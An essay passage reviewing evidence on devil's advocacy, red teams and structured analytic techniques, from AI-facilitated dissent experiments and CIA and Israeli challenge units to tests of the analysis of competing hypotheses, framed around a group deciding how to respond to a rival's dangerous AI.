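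This is good evidence for AI facilitation but weaker evidence for devil's advocacy, because the experiment did not test the three kinds of message separately. A group also counted as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate. The odds of a unanimous vote, right or wrong, were more than four times as high in facilitated groups, so part of the gain may have come from getting holdouts to vote with the majority. That was useful in this task, but a safeguard against shared error should not make it easier for a group to agree on a wrong answer. Each member's information also pointed to a different candidate, so these groups contained real disagreement from the start.

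Unequal power creates a further difficulty. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) put 48 people into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". They gave the two ranks different priorities and told the seniors they would decide whether the junior got a bonus. The groups discussed a promotion and the choice of a contractor. About every eight messages, an AI system questioned the emerging consensus. Seniors and juniors were both more satisfied with the process and the outcome than without it, but juniors did not feel significantly safer about speaking up.

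*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 96 people in 24 groups. Juniors' ratings of how safe they felt with AI counterarguments are identical to those in the 2025 paper, so the later paper probably includes the earlier groups and is not an independent replication. The 2026 paper adds a version in which the junior could privately send an objection to the AI, which would reword it and post it as its own. This was meant to protect juniors, but their average safety rating fell to 3.17 out of 7, from 4.25 without AI. They could watch the seniors disregard an objection that was secretly theirs, and one senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

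Final decisions matched the seniors' preferences about 80% of the time, and the AI left those decisions largely unchanged. This shows that a group can produce plenty of objections, feel better about its discussion and still decide much as it would have anyway. It doesn't show that the seniors were wrong, because the tasks had no correct answer. Lee and colleagues suggest making members respond to each counterargument before deciding, perhaps with a short written reply. This would at least make it harder to ignore an objection unnoticed.

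### When nobody in the group disagrees

The advice to protect dissenters assumes that the group has some. Greitemeyer and colleagues formed mixed groups by first asking people individually what they preferred and then putting together those who differed. A founder who picks colleagues because they agree does the opposite, so anonymous channels and promises of no retaliation may work as intended and still bring in no objections.

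How members are selected can greatly change the chance that a group includes a dissenter. Suppose a fifth of the people qualified to join would think a certain plan mistaken. Five members picked at random would have a 67% chance of including at least one of them. If the founder's choices cut the share to 2% among those who join, the chance would fall below 10%. Even random selection would produce two or more dissenters only 26% of the time, so a group that wants to be sure of some disagreement has to recruit people who disagree.

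As the experimenters' own procedure suggests, the group could ask candidates for written answers to the factual questions its decisions will depend on, such as how close rivals are to building dangerous AI, before they learn what the group thinks. It could then make sure that it admits people whose answers differ. Mixing nationalities or professions is a poor substitute for asking. Nemeth points out to Schlitz that American presidents appoint cabinets that vary in sex and ethnicity but choose the members for loyalty and similar ideology. Members with different knowledge are useful too, and Business Standard's extract recommends giving roles to experts from different fields rather than appointing artificial dissenters.

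Recruits should share the group's aim but differ about the facts. Someone who rejects the aim will object to every plan, and the others will learn little from the objections. The group should probably recruit more than one dissenter, because a lone dissenter usually loses. Nemeth says that almost 90% of jury verdicts match the majority on the first ballot. It may also be wise not to introduce the recruits as people hired to disagree, because devil's advocates fared badly even when everyone knew they were sincere.

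Recruiting dissenters would be difficult because the people doing it have been choosing allies, and secrecy leaves them fewer candidates. If Critch is right, a team planning to act by force will also repel many of those most likely to question it. Even a dissenter who joins may adopt the group's view after a year of working with the others, or may oppose one plan and support the next. The group would therefore need to collect private opinions again before each major decision, and bring in someone new if those opinions all matched.

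A group that cannot find a real dissenter has to construct the objections itself, and it should probably spend more than one meeting on them. Nemeth describes an investment firm, Finchwood Capital, that requires a written case against each purchase after it has decided to buy. The writer spends several days on the case, then defends it under questioning. Nemeth considers this about as close to authentic dissent as a group can get without a dissenter, but the evidence is one firm's practice, not an experiment.

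## Challenge offices and red teams in intelligence and war planning

Armies and intelligence agencies have often assigned a separate team or a permanent office to challenge their conclusions. A red team works apart from the people it is checking, has its own staff and time, and is free to conclude that they are right. Its objections are therefore more informative than those of a devil's advocate, who usually works in the same meeting and from the same papers as everyone else.

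People use the term "red team" for several jobs. Some red teams list a plan's assumptions and ask what would happen if one were false. Others play the adversary and try to beat the plan in a war game or break into a network. Still others reanalyze the same evidence to see whether they reach the same conclusion. A team doing one of these jobs can easily miss what another would catch. Gerber (2026), in *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?*, points out that a plan can do well in a war game and still rest on a false belief about, for example, how capable a partner's forces are. In 1961 an officer playing Castro could have shown how quickly the beach would fall, but would have had no particular reason to ask whether Kennedy still believed that the exiles could escape to the mountains.

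### Colby's challenge mechanism

William Colby had been director of the CIA for a month when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. In its bulletin for that day, the agency told American leaders that neither side seemed bent on starting a war, and that a military adventure would be suicidal for Syria's president. Colby wrote to Henry Kissinger afterwards that the agencies somehow had to build an "automatic challenge" to the consensus into their analysis.

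In January 1974 General Daniel Graham, a deputy of Colby's, had an officer play devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts, then asked how to make such roles permanent. Staff studied that question until November, interviewing current and former managers because they could make a challenge procedure succeed or fail. The options ranged from a single temporary challenger to a new office as large as the whole group of national intelligence officers, who oversaw the government's main estimates.

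Most of the managers opposed making any of this permanent. They argued that analysts should work out disagreements among themselves while drafting. They said an assigned opponent drifts into extreme positions because everybody knows it is an act. One asked what policymakers were supposed to do, other than worry, with a second opinion that the agency had no grounds for believing. These objections are reasonable, and the experiments on devil's advocates support some of them. But the study also found that the options managers accepted most readily were generally the ones least likely to have a real effect.

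Richard Shryock, whose division had produced the study, thought a challenger's main job was to help analysts notice what they had overlooked. He wanted someone who did not share their preconceptions or read all the current reporting. George Carver, who supervised the national intelligence officers, replied to the idea in a memo headed "Devilish Advocacy". He conceded that papers needed particular care when they were nearly unanimous or when a mistake could be disastrous, but thought the existing officers could provide that care.

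In February 1975 Graham's successor, General Samuel Wilson, offered Colby a compromise. Carver's office would appoint a senior officer as devil's advocate, normally only for papers that were unusually important, clearly controversial, or seriously harmful if wrong. No record of a decision by Colby has turned up. In 1982 an internal CIA review panel was still recommending that the agency test devil's advocacy on one or two subjects.

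Nobody in this case opposed dissent, and according to a 1973 staff note, everyone wanted a challenge mechanism. The idea failed over the details, and the people it would have inconvenienced had a large say in those. A controlling group that asks its planners what sort of red team they would find workable will probably run into a similar problem.

### Team A and Team B

The best-known American experiment came from outside the agencies. In August 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board asked for a competing analysis of Soviet strategic weapons. Colby, who had wanted an automatic challenge, put the board off by promising that the next regular estimate would address its concerns. The board asked again in 1976, and Colby's successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed.

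In each of the three exercises, Team A consisted of the analysts already working on the estimate, and Team B of people whom Bush and a committee of the board had selected. The B teams on Soviet air defences and missile accuracy worked constructively with the analysts and attracted no publicity. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, examined the much broader subject of Soviet aims. It produced a long polemic against Team A, which someone promptly leaked to help the campaign against détente, and Bush was angry. At one point Pipes's team treated the lack of evidence for a new Soviet method of detecting submarines as a sign that Moscow might already have deployed one.

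Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran known for his work on analysts' biases, remembered the exercise as "predictable failure and entrenched warfare". Two of the three panels didn't deserve that description, but they are mostly forgotten. The panels probably differed partly because of the questions they were given. People can use test data to argue about a missile's accuracy, whereas almost any Soviet action could be fitted to a theory of Soviet intentions. The choice of members mattered too. In 2005, the presidential commission that investigated the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons recommended formal contrarian analysis, but warned against Team B's flaw of arguing only for a harder line.

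That flaw would be dangerous in a controlling group. If the red team consisted of people who already thought the group too complacent about a rival's AI, they would push it toward drastic action. The group could then believe it had tested its views when it had only heard a stronger version of them.

### The Red Cell, a war game and a raid

Two days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, CIA director George Tenet ordered the agency to create the Red Cell, a small unit that would think unconventionally about whatever seemed important. Its memos were explicitly meant to provoke thought and did not claim to be the agency's considered view. The unit was much easier to accept than Colby's proposals because no analyst had to give way to it. By March 2003, its report numbers had reached 107.

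It is hard to tell what the Red Cell's reports changed, because a memo meant only to provoke thought cannot really be wrong or ignored. The unit was a year old in October 2002, when American agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Having a unit for unconventional thinking evidently didn't keep the agencies from getting their most important judgment of those years wrong.

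In the summer of 2002 the American military held Millennium Challenge, a war game that cost about $250 million and involved some 13,500 people. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the red force, which represented a hostile state in the Persian Gulf. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that the Americans could not intercept them, then struck first with missiles and small boats. The simulated attack sank more than a dozen ships, including an aircraft carrier.

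The officers running the game restored the fleet and carried on. They also told the red force to switch on its air-defence radars, which made them easy to destroy, and ruled out some of its other moves. Van Riper gave up command partway through and complained that the result had become scripted, which the organisers' final report later acknowledged. The organisers had a fair reason to restore the ships, because thousands of troops had gathered for live exercises that still had to take place. But they didn't need to constrain the red force afterwards. The command that ran the game had also developed the ideas it was testing. The criticism was clear and reached very senior people, who responded by changing the test.

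The reviews before the May 2011 raid on Abbottabad, Pakistan, had a more receptive audience. CIA analysts had followed a courier to a walled compound where they thought Osama bin Laden was living, but nobody had identified him there. The CIA had its own people review the case. Then Michael Leiter, head of the National Counterterrorism Center, had analysts who were new to the case look for other explanations of the same evidence.

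According to later accounts, the CIA's lead analyst put the chance that bin Laden was there at about 95%, its deputy director Michael Morell at about 60%, and the most doubtful member of Leiter's team at about 40%. Morell told President Obama that the estimates differed because of people's experience, not their information. Those who had lived through the Iraq error were warier than those who had spent recent years successfully tracking al-Qaeda. Obama treated the odds as even and ordered the raid, which killed bin Laden.

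The reviews may not have altered anything, so this isn't clearly a success for red teaming. A review can change a decision only if its answer might cross the point at which the leader would choose differently. If Obama would have gone ahead at 40%, none of the estimates could have stopped him. Bin Laden's presence also doesn't show that 95% was a better estimate than 40%, since something with a 40% chance happens quite often. The fresh team worked from the same intelligence, so it could catch mistakes in reasoning but probably not in the underlying reports.

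The reviews did give Obama a more honest picture of how uncertain his advisers were. They might have mattered a great deal if the lowest estimate had been 10%.

### Israel's devil's advocate unit

Israel has run the longest experiment of this kind. Its main analytical agency, the military intelligence directorate Aman, had also failed to expect the attack of October 1973. Aman's analysts believed that Egypt would not attack until it could hope to regain all the land it had lost in 1967, and they explained away the preparations they saw. After the war, Aman set up a department to challenge its own assessments. Israelis often call it *Ipcha Mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud meaning roughly that the opposite is more likely. Pascovich (2018), in *The Devil's Advocate in Intelligence*, writes that such offices aim to present a contrary assessment, sometimes an artificial one, so that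 analysts and decision-makers start to doubt the prevailing view.

Kuperwasser (2007), who had held senior posts in Israeli intelligence, describes how the unit worked in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms*. It criticised papers by Aman's analysts, wrote its own papers arguing the other way, and examined sudden changes for the worse that the defence establishment thought unlikely. The staff were experienced officers whom the analysts respected, and their memos went straight to the head of Aman and to all the major decision-makers. Any analyst could also write a "different opinion" memo disagreeing with his or her own department, but analysts rarely did. Kuperwasser suggests this may be because official assessments already included their views, though people also tend not to use a right that might annoy their superiors. He thought these arrangements kept thinking within Israeli intelligence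 diverse.

The unit's design was close to ideal on paper, since it was permanent, had good staff and did not depend on the analysts to pass on its memos. People who had worked in it were franker about the difficulties. INSS's *Intelligence Supervision* (2024) reviews a history of the unit by David Sternberg, David Siman-Tov and Doron Matza, who prefer the name "red team". They explain that analysts often write their conclusions too vaguely, or mix several arguments together, which leaves a critic struggling to find a definite claim to attack. An aggressive critic also damages relations with the research division and may lose access to its discussions, and then raises objections that overlook points already made. The book recommends combining confrontation with dialogue.

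According to the book, the unit's effectiveness depended on how much the head of Aman trusted the head of the unit. This is a serious weakness in a safeguard, because a chief who dislikes criticism needs the unit most and can let it shrink. Tamir Hayman turned the unit into a civilian body when he was head of Aman. By 2023 it consisted of one civilian employee and a few reservists, according to *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024).

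### Four warnings in September 2023

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Islamist movement that ruled Gaza, broke through the border fence. Its fighters and others who followed them killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted 251. Israeli leaders had believed that Hamas was deterred, and that it cared more about governing Gaza than about fighting.

The head of the devil's advocate unit had told them otherwise. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* relays a television report based on a letter the unnamed officer wrote that December. By this account, he sent out papers on 21 and 26 September that reached all the decision-makers in the army and the political leadership. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because events were turning against it. Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving toward normal relations, and the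 Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival, was showing signs of recovery. He made the same case in a speech at an annual strategic assessment on 26 September, and again the next day at a debate before the head of Aman.

This account depends on a letter one officer wrote two months after the disaster, when everyone involved had reason to show that they had seen it coming. Wagner (2024), in *Israel's Intelligence Failure Prior to 7 October 2023*, suspects more generally that someone chose the early leaks to keep attention on the army's failures and away from the politicians'. Still, the letter gives dates and recipients that others could check, so inventing the account would have been risky.

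If the account is accurate, the warnings were right about Hamas's intentions but gave no date or place, and "confrontation" could have meant another round of rocket fire. Hanauer and Connell cite a headline quoting the officer as having imagined terrorist attacks and kidnapping attempts, much less than what happened. Even a commander who fully believed the papers might have sent only a few more patrols.

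Other people had detailed evidence of Hamas's preparations. Aman had obtained a Hamas plan for a large-scale invasion and called it Jericho Wall. In the summer of 2023 a non-commissioned officer known publicly as V, who worked in Aman's eavesdropping service, reported that a Hamas exercise closely followed the plan. A lieutenant colonel answered that it sounded "imaginary". Women soldiers who watched the border through cameras reported men with maps studying the fence, at first once or twice a week and eventually almost constantly. Hanauer and Connell report that a commander threatened one of the soldiers with a court martial if she kept talking about "nonsense".

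The unit had an argument for why Hamas would attack soon, and V and the border observers had evidence of how. The argument and the evidence would have made each other far more convincing, but apparently nobody combined them. A unit of one civilian and some reservists could not read everything the directorate collected, and V's reports seem to have stopped at middle-ranking officers. A challenge office with excellent access to senior leaders can still fail if it has poor access to what lower-ranking staff report.

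Senior people had doubts too. Amit Saar, the general in charge of Aman's research division, had drafted an emergency warning that Iran, Hamas and the Lebanese group Hezbollah thought the moment was right to strike. He had permission to send it to the prime minister and the security cabinet, and planned to do so after the holiday of Simchat Torah, the day Hamas attacked.

### What the inquiries found

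The army reported the findings of its own investigation in February 2025. Michigan Public's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025) quotes a summary in which the army traces its misreading of Hamas back over decades and says that Hamas used deception to reinforce it. Ynet adds that officers assumed Military Intelligence "knew everything" and that Hamas would not start a war without some warning. This assumption made the rest especially hard to challenge. Officers who were certain that a real attack would show up in the intelligence would find the lack of definite proof reassuring and give very little weight to an argument from Saudi diplomacy.

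Earlier alarms had made new warnings easier to dismiss. On the night of the attack, agents of the Shin Bet, the internal security service, noticed that Hamas members were activating Israeli SIM cards. They dismissed this because a similar number had been activated a year before, according to Michigan Public's report on the service's own inquiry. Some Israeli reports say that Hamas had also planned to attack at Passover that spring but called it off after seeing Israeli forces move, and that the army then recorded the episode as a false alarm. If those reports are true, the Passover warning was correct but still reduced people's trust in the next one.

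In November 2025 a committee under Major General Sami Turgeman finished reviewing 25 of the Israeli army's investigations into the October 7 attack. Israel National News reported its conclusion that units held high-quality information that could have prompted an alert, so the surprise did not come from a lack of intelligence. TRT World's *Israel's army chief calls for 'systemic' probe into October 7 'failures'* quotes the committee's finding that "despite the warning" the army had not taken the steps needed to improve its readiness. The six causes the committee listed included the failure to engage with the Jericho Wall plan and a flawed organisational culture. It also found that the army had not yet properly investigated how it handled the plan or years of intelligence reports. The army assigned that investigation to another general, Roni Numa, who puts much of the blame on reliance on technology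 in Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026).

Court papers that became public in October 2026 show how people can discuss a challenge to their view without seriously considering it. Aryeh Amidror, the intelligence officer of the army's Gaza Division, was contesting his dismissal. According to Israel National News' *Gaza intelligence officer's explosive defense revealed* (2026), Amidror said that he had never simply dismissed V's warnings and had himself initiated a discussion to question the prevailing view. But he did not invite V to present her assessment, and he acknowledged that the discussion was set for after the holidays. He may well have been sincere, because an officer who thinks an attack is unlikely will naturally see little urgency in debating that belief and will schedule the debate for a convenient week.

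These inquiries explain little about why the devil's advocate in particular had no effect. The Turgeman committee's announced findings do not mention the unit, and the committee did not examine dealings between the army and the politicians, who reportedly received two of the four warnings. Only a broader inquiry could examine those dealings. On the third anniversary of the attack, *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* (Helm, 2026) reported that Israel still had no state commission.

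Outside writers who have tried to explain the failure disagree about the remedy. Hanauer and Connell think the unit was much too small, but doubt that any number of staff would have persuaded leaders who refused to be persuaded. Wagner blames Aman's preference for intuition over step-by-step methods, and argues that analysts who discount a warning should have to record why. Ben-Zur (2026), in *Questions Remain About Leadership Failures in the Aftermath of Oct. 7*, focuses on political leaders. Israel's prime minister has enormous authority over intelligence, but no procedure requires him to use it to question what the agencies tell him. The inquiry into the 1973 war had already criticised politicians for failing to question the agencies. Ben-Zur also notes that the Shin Bet, rather than Aman, had the main responsibility for warning of war from Gaza. The challenge unit was therefore in the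 wrong agency for this threat, and attempts to create a similar one in the Shin Bet failed, according to the history that INSS reviews.

Past experience suggests that Israel may not change its intelligence system much. Roll, in *Who Should Provide Strategic Warning to Israel?*, finds that earlier intelligence errors led to repeated reviews but no far-reaching reform, because the agencies resisted it and senior politicians lacked the resolve to insist on it.

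Wagner's proposal seems the most useful for a controlling group, since it doesn't require anyone to be persuaded. Like the written replies that Lee and colleagues suggested, it makes a warning harder to ignore. The group could also require leaders to record what evidence would change their minds, and it could make warnings easier to act on. Meir Ohayon, who commanded one of the first battalions to respond on 7 October, said that an hour's notice would have been enough to get his fighters out and equipped. Air and naval forces reportedly went on higher alert that night, but commanders left the ground troops' alert level unchanged because they didn't want to tip Hamas off.

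The Israeli unit also had a harder task than many red teams would. It was warning against inaction, so its audience had to move troops and spend money because of an argument. A red team that opposes an irreversible action only has to persuade the group to wait, which should be easier unless the group believes that waiting will kill everyone.

### Counting the successes

These cases, which make challenge offices look fairly ineffective, are a biased sample. When a red team persuades planners to drop a bad plan, there is no disaster, so there is usually no inquiry and the papers stay secret. After a disaster, investigators search the files for anyone who gave a warning, and in a large organisation they will nearly always find someone. They have much less reason to look for people who warned of things that never happened.

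The missing warnings matter when judging the Israeli unit. Suppose it had written ten papers a year predicting a sudden attack. That would make 500 papers between 1973 and 2023, for one surprise on the scale of 7 October. Leaders who ignored almost all of them would usually have been right, and they would have had no obvious way to tell the correct paper from the other 499. The real number isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether the unit's work in September 2023 showed unusual insight or was routine. Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza would object to this test because, in their view, the unit succeeds if it makes analysts compete over interpretations, even when its own assessment is wrong. They may be right, but their standard makes it very hard to show that the unit has failed.

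Favourable cases are also biased, because supporters of red teams choose most of them. The largest popular collection is Micah Zenko's book *Red Team* (2015), which draws heavily on interviews with practitioners. Zenko includes failures, and his first rule is that the boss must buy in, which fits the Israeli finding about trust. But if success depends on the boss's support, the successes are harder to interpret. A leader who wants criticism enough to protect a red team probably also listens to criticism from other people, so the leader may deserve some of the credit given to the team.

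An organisation could find out more by recording every challenge as it is made, along with what the challenger predicted, what the leaders did and what happened. An agency that makes hundreds of judgments a year would learn something from this record fairly soon. A controlling group could learn this way only from its smaller decisions, and would have to hope that the result also held for the large one.

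### Red teams in American war planning today

The United States built up red teams after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when commanders concluded that planners had overestimated the Iraqi security forces and failed to foresee the insurgency. According to Gerber, who served on US Central Command's red team in 2012–13, the Army opened a school in 2004 to teach planners to recognise bias and question assumptions, and many of the major commands had adopted the methods within a decade. Official doctrine later encouraged commanders to use red teams for independent review. But the Army closed the school in 2021 without naming a successor, and many commands disbanded the teams that examined the commands' own reasoning.

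Many of the same commands kept their "red cells", which imitate the enemy. As Colby's staff might have predicted, the teams that survived were the kind that gives planners the least trouble. A red cell tests how well a plan would work, and everyone can enjoy beating it, whereas a team that examines assumptions may conclude that the planners should not be writing the plan at all.

Gerber's own examples date from 2013, when Central Command's plans assumed that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban after the international mission ended, and that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon fall. The red team questioned both assumptions. Later events supported its doubts, as the Taliban took Kabul in 2021 and Assad stayed in power until December 2024. The planners did not dispute the team's doubts, but they had no procedure for writing an alternative plan without an order, and nothing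 required them to show alternatives to the decision-makers. The two cases show how an organisation can accept a criticism without acting on it, but they cannot show how often the red team was right, because a former member of the team selected them.

Gerber wants planners to present red-team findings to commanders and to record their reasons for setting any aside. American intelligence analysts already work under a comparable rule that requires them to state their main assumptions and present credible alternatives. Gerber would also have planners recheck their assumptions every time they revise a plan, and use forecasts to flag assumptions that no longer fit events. Gerber would assign permanent red teams only to commands that plan continuously for high-stakes wars. Gerber thinks these measures are becoming more urgent as the military brings AI into planning, because an AI system can produce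 confident conclusions from assumptions that nobody has checked.

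## Tests of structured techniques for intelligence analysis

A structured analytic technique is a step-by-step procedure that intelligence analysts use to expose and correct their own biases, for instance by listing the assumptions behind a conclusion or by scoring several explanations against the same evidence. American agencies have trained analysts in these techniques for about two decades. A controlling group could adopt them in an afternoon because they require only an analyst and paper, whereas a challenge office needs staff, access to secrets and a chief who tolerates it.

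### A duty to consider alternatives

The techniques spread after two failures, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken judgment about Iraq's weapons. In December 2004 the U.S. Congress passed the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*. It required the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the U.S. intelligence agencies, to make someone responsible for ensuring that the agencies conduct "alternative analysis" of their conclusions "as appropriate". The only structured technique the Act mentions is red-team analysis, which it gives as a common name for alternative analysis, although researchers often say the Act mandates structured techniques.

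Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2015), contains the more detailed rules. Analysts must use reasoning techniques that "reveal and mitigate bias". They should assess plausible alternative hypotheses, particularly when an unlikely event would have a large impact, and name the signs that would change their judgment.

Hardly anyone had checked whether the techniques reveal and mitigate bias. In the 2016 RAND report *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce found no agency that routinely measured how the techniques affected its analysis. The agencies reviewed samples of their finished papers for quality, but the reviewers did not try to assess whether the judgments had proved accurate.

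### Scoring hypotheses against evidence

Richards Heuer, the CIA veteran who remembered Team B unfavourably, devised the best-known technique, the analysis of competing hypotheses. He was worried about confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already thinks and to rely on it too much. Supporting evidence is often weak because it fits other explanations as well. Hamas's restraint before October 2023, for example, fitted both the belief that Israel had deterred it and a plan to attack later.

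The analyst lists every hypothesis across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then scores each cell from +2 (highly consistent) to −2 (highly inconsistent). The analyst removes evidence that doesn't distinguish between the hypotheses and adds up only the negative scores. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks as the most likely. Finally, the analyst checks how far the result depends on a few pieces of evidence and lists future events that would change it.

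Suppose a controlling group wants to know how close a rival laboratory is to building a dangerous AI. The evidence here is invented, but the scores come from an example by the technique's critics.

| Evidence | Months away | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| It has bought a huge number of chips | +2 | 0 |
| It has stopped publishing research | +2 | 0 |
| Its staff are working nights and weekends | +2 | +1 |
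| A former employee says a very large training run has begun | +2 | 0 |
| Its chief scientist has just resigned | −2 | −1 |
| Sum of the negative scores | −2 | −1 |

The technique favours "years away" because it leaves out four strong pieces of evidence for "months away". Under Bayes' rule, which includes them, if each of the four is twice as likely when the rival is months away as when it is years away, and the resignation is a third as likely, the evidence favours "months away" by 16 to 3. A group that had thought the two equally likely should now put the probability of "months away" at 84%.

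Bayes' rule can also mislead, because its result depends on the starting probability and on whether the items of evidence are independent. If the group had initially thought "months away" only 10% likely, the same evidence would raise that to 37%. If all four supporting items came from the same former employee, they might deserve little more weight than one, which would cut the 84% to about 40%. The table includes neither the starting probability nor any adjustment for items that share a source.

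### What happened when people used it

In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) tested the technique on 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months' experience. They randomly assigned half to learn it in their organisation's half-day course and then use it. The others could work however they liked and took the course afterwards. Everyone judged the probability that a captured man belonged to each of four fictional tribes. They knew each tribe's share of the population, how common twelve traits were in each tribe, and which traits the man had. If the traits are independent, the correct probabilities were 46%, 31%, 15% and 8%.

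Analysts who used the technique missed these figures by 26 percentage points on average, while analysts who didn't use it missed by 21. Random numbers would have missed by 33. The difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14), so the experiment doesn't establish that the technique did harm. But the plausible effects range from an improvement of two points to a worsening of eleven, so a large benefit is unlikely.

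One result did favour the technique, as its users were much better at telling which traits were informative. The analysts' written work suggests why they failed to turn this into better probabilities. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, found that only 3 of the 25 users took account of how large each tribe was, compared with 13 of the 25 others. Only five users followed the rule of counting only contrary evidence. Nine users reached a conclusion that did not match their own analysis, which none of the others did in the 16 cases where the researchers could tell. Nine users picked the right tribe, as did eight of the others.

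Intelligence analysts rarely get a problem this well defined. Mandel and colleagues reply that a technique that fails on an easy problem is unlikely to succeed on an unclear one. That is fair as far as the arithmetic goes, but the puzzle left out two difficulties that Heuer had in mind. The analysts did not have to think of hypotheses, because they received a complete list, and they had no reason to want the man to belong to any particular tribe.

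Later experiments were more realistic in some respects. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) had 227 Canadian graduates use vague background checks and informants of varying reliability to judge whether graffiti was the work of a gang member or a street artist. Those who used the technique were no more consistent than the others. Karvetski and Mandel also describe an experiment they had run with Irwin, in which people gave probabilities before and after using the technique. The average of their judgments was more accurate before they used it. Users also tended to count two perfectly correlated clues as if they were separate, the mistake that the rival-laboratory table can lead to.

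The technique has not reliably reduced confirmation bias either. Whitesmith found in 2019 that it reduced neither this bias nor the influence of the order in which evidence arrives. An earlier experiment by Lehner and colleagues, with only 24 participants, found less bias among novices who used it but not among people with analytic experience. Maegherman and colleagues gave 191 law students a criminal case. Those who had learned the technique did no better than those who had only read about cognitive bias, and only about a third of those who had learned it used the technique's table.

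These six experiments show little or no overall benefit to judgment and possibly some harm, although parts of the procedure may help. Mandel, a persistent critic of the technique, co-wrote the reports of three of them, but the other three give it little more support.

A newer experiment suggests that even the table's layout could be wrong. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, gave 161 students and staff at a British university evidence that had already been rated for consistency with the hypotheses. When the hypotheses were in columns, as Heuer prescribed, 38% of participants avoided relying on supporting evidence alone, compared with 61% when the hypotheses were in rows. In a second study, of 62 Dutch military analysts and cadets, two-thirds weighed evidence on both sides and only 19% relied on supporting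 evidence alone. These participants also had no stake in the answer, but the result raises the question of how many analysts have the bias that the technique is meant to correct.

### How a remedy can add error

Mandel and Tetlock (2018) explain in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* why a sensible-looking technique might make judgment worse. Many biases have an opposite, so a warning against one can push people into the other. Agencies warn their analysts against overconfidence, yet studies of real strategic forecasts have found analysts underconfident, giving probabilities closer to 50% than their record justified. More warnings would make such forecasts even vaguer. Repeated warnings about rash action could likewise leave a controlling group too cautious to act on good evidence of a real danger. The group would need to know which way it errs before choosing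 a remedy.

They also argue that a procedure with many loosely defined steps adds random error, because it gives people many chances to differ for no good reason. Heuer's table depends on "consistency", but one analyst may take this to mean how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, and another how probable the hypothesis is given the evidence. Even analysts who agree about the evidence can get opposite results. Suppose they all think that five items count mildly against hypothesis A and three items count more heavily against B. All of them score A at −5. An analyst who gives −2 readily will score B at −6 and prefer A, while one who almost never gives −2 will score B at −3 and prefer B.

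### The practitioners' defence

Heuer thought common sense was enough to justify his technique. When colleagues suggested in 2010 that someone should test it, he asked whether anyone could doubt that several hypotheses are a better starting point than one, and he questioned the need for "an empirical analysis". He added that he would be inclined to ignore any test that did not copy exactly how the intelligence agencies use the technique. By then he had already called it "proven" in his chapter on it, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*.

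Other defenders offer more evidence. A dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, reviewed a large sample of research and found moderate to strong evidence for Heuer's technique, brainstorming and devil's advocacy. Mandel and colleagues reject a similar published conclusion because the studies behind it were small or lacked proper control groups. Artner and colleagues mention a study from 2000 in which structured hypothesis testing markedly improved military analysts' accuracy in one experiment but had little effect in another.

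Practitioners also value the techniques for reasons that accuracy tests don't measure. A completed table records what the analyst considered, so a colleague can find the cell they disagree about. This could help a controlling group, whose members might otherwise argue at length about a conclusion before discovering that they differ over one report. The record is less useful if analysts set their own table aside, as nine of the British analysts did.

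The experiments also cover only a small part of what agencies do. Artner and colleagues looked for visible signs of the techniques in finished papers from 2013 and 2014, and found them in 6 of 29 CIA assessments, 4 of 14 papers from the National Intelligence Council, and 8 of 20 papers from the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. Most of these 18 papers used alternative scenarios. One used a Team A/Team B debate, and none visibly used Heuer's technique, though analysts may have used it without saying so. We can therefore infer little from the failure of Heuer's technique about the scenario exercises that analysts seem to prefer.

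Artner and colleagues thought that the papers that used structured techniques covered a wider range of outcomes, while the others tended to assume that current trends would continue. A paper built around several scenarios is almost certain to cover a wider range, and this doesn't show that readers made better decisions. Still, a group that has considered only one future would probably benefit from having to write down a second.

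### Averaging and correcting the numbers

Mandel and colleagues got much better results by adjusting the analysts' answers arithmetically. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, because the man had to belong to exactly one tribe. On average they added up to 177% for analysts who used the technique and 154% for the rest. Mandel and colleagues replaced each analyst's answers with the closest set that did add up to 100%. For example, 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% total 120%, so each loses five points. This cut the average error from 23 points to 15, a reduction of 35%. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts reduced the error to 9 points, 61% below the original.

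Most of the gain from averaging came with the first two or three people. Some of the gain did not come from their knowledge, because averaging random numbers reduced the error about as much, by pulling extreme values toward the middle. But averaging across people also made the ranking of the four tribes more accurate, which averaging random numbers did not do.

Correcting for consistency will help less with some questions. When the same analysts estimated the probabilities that the man was friendly and that he was hostile, the two already added up to nearly 100%. A controlling group that asks only whether a rival is dangerous, yes or no, will therefore have little to correct and will have to rely on averaging.

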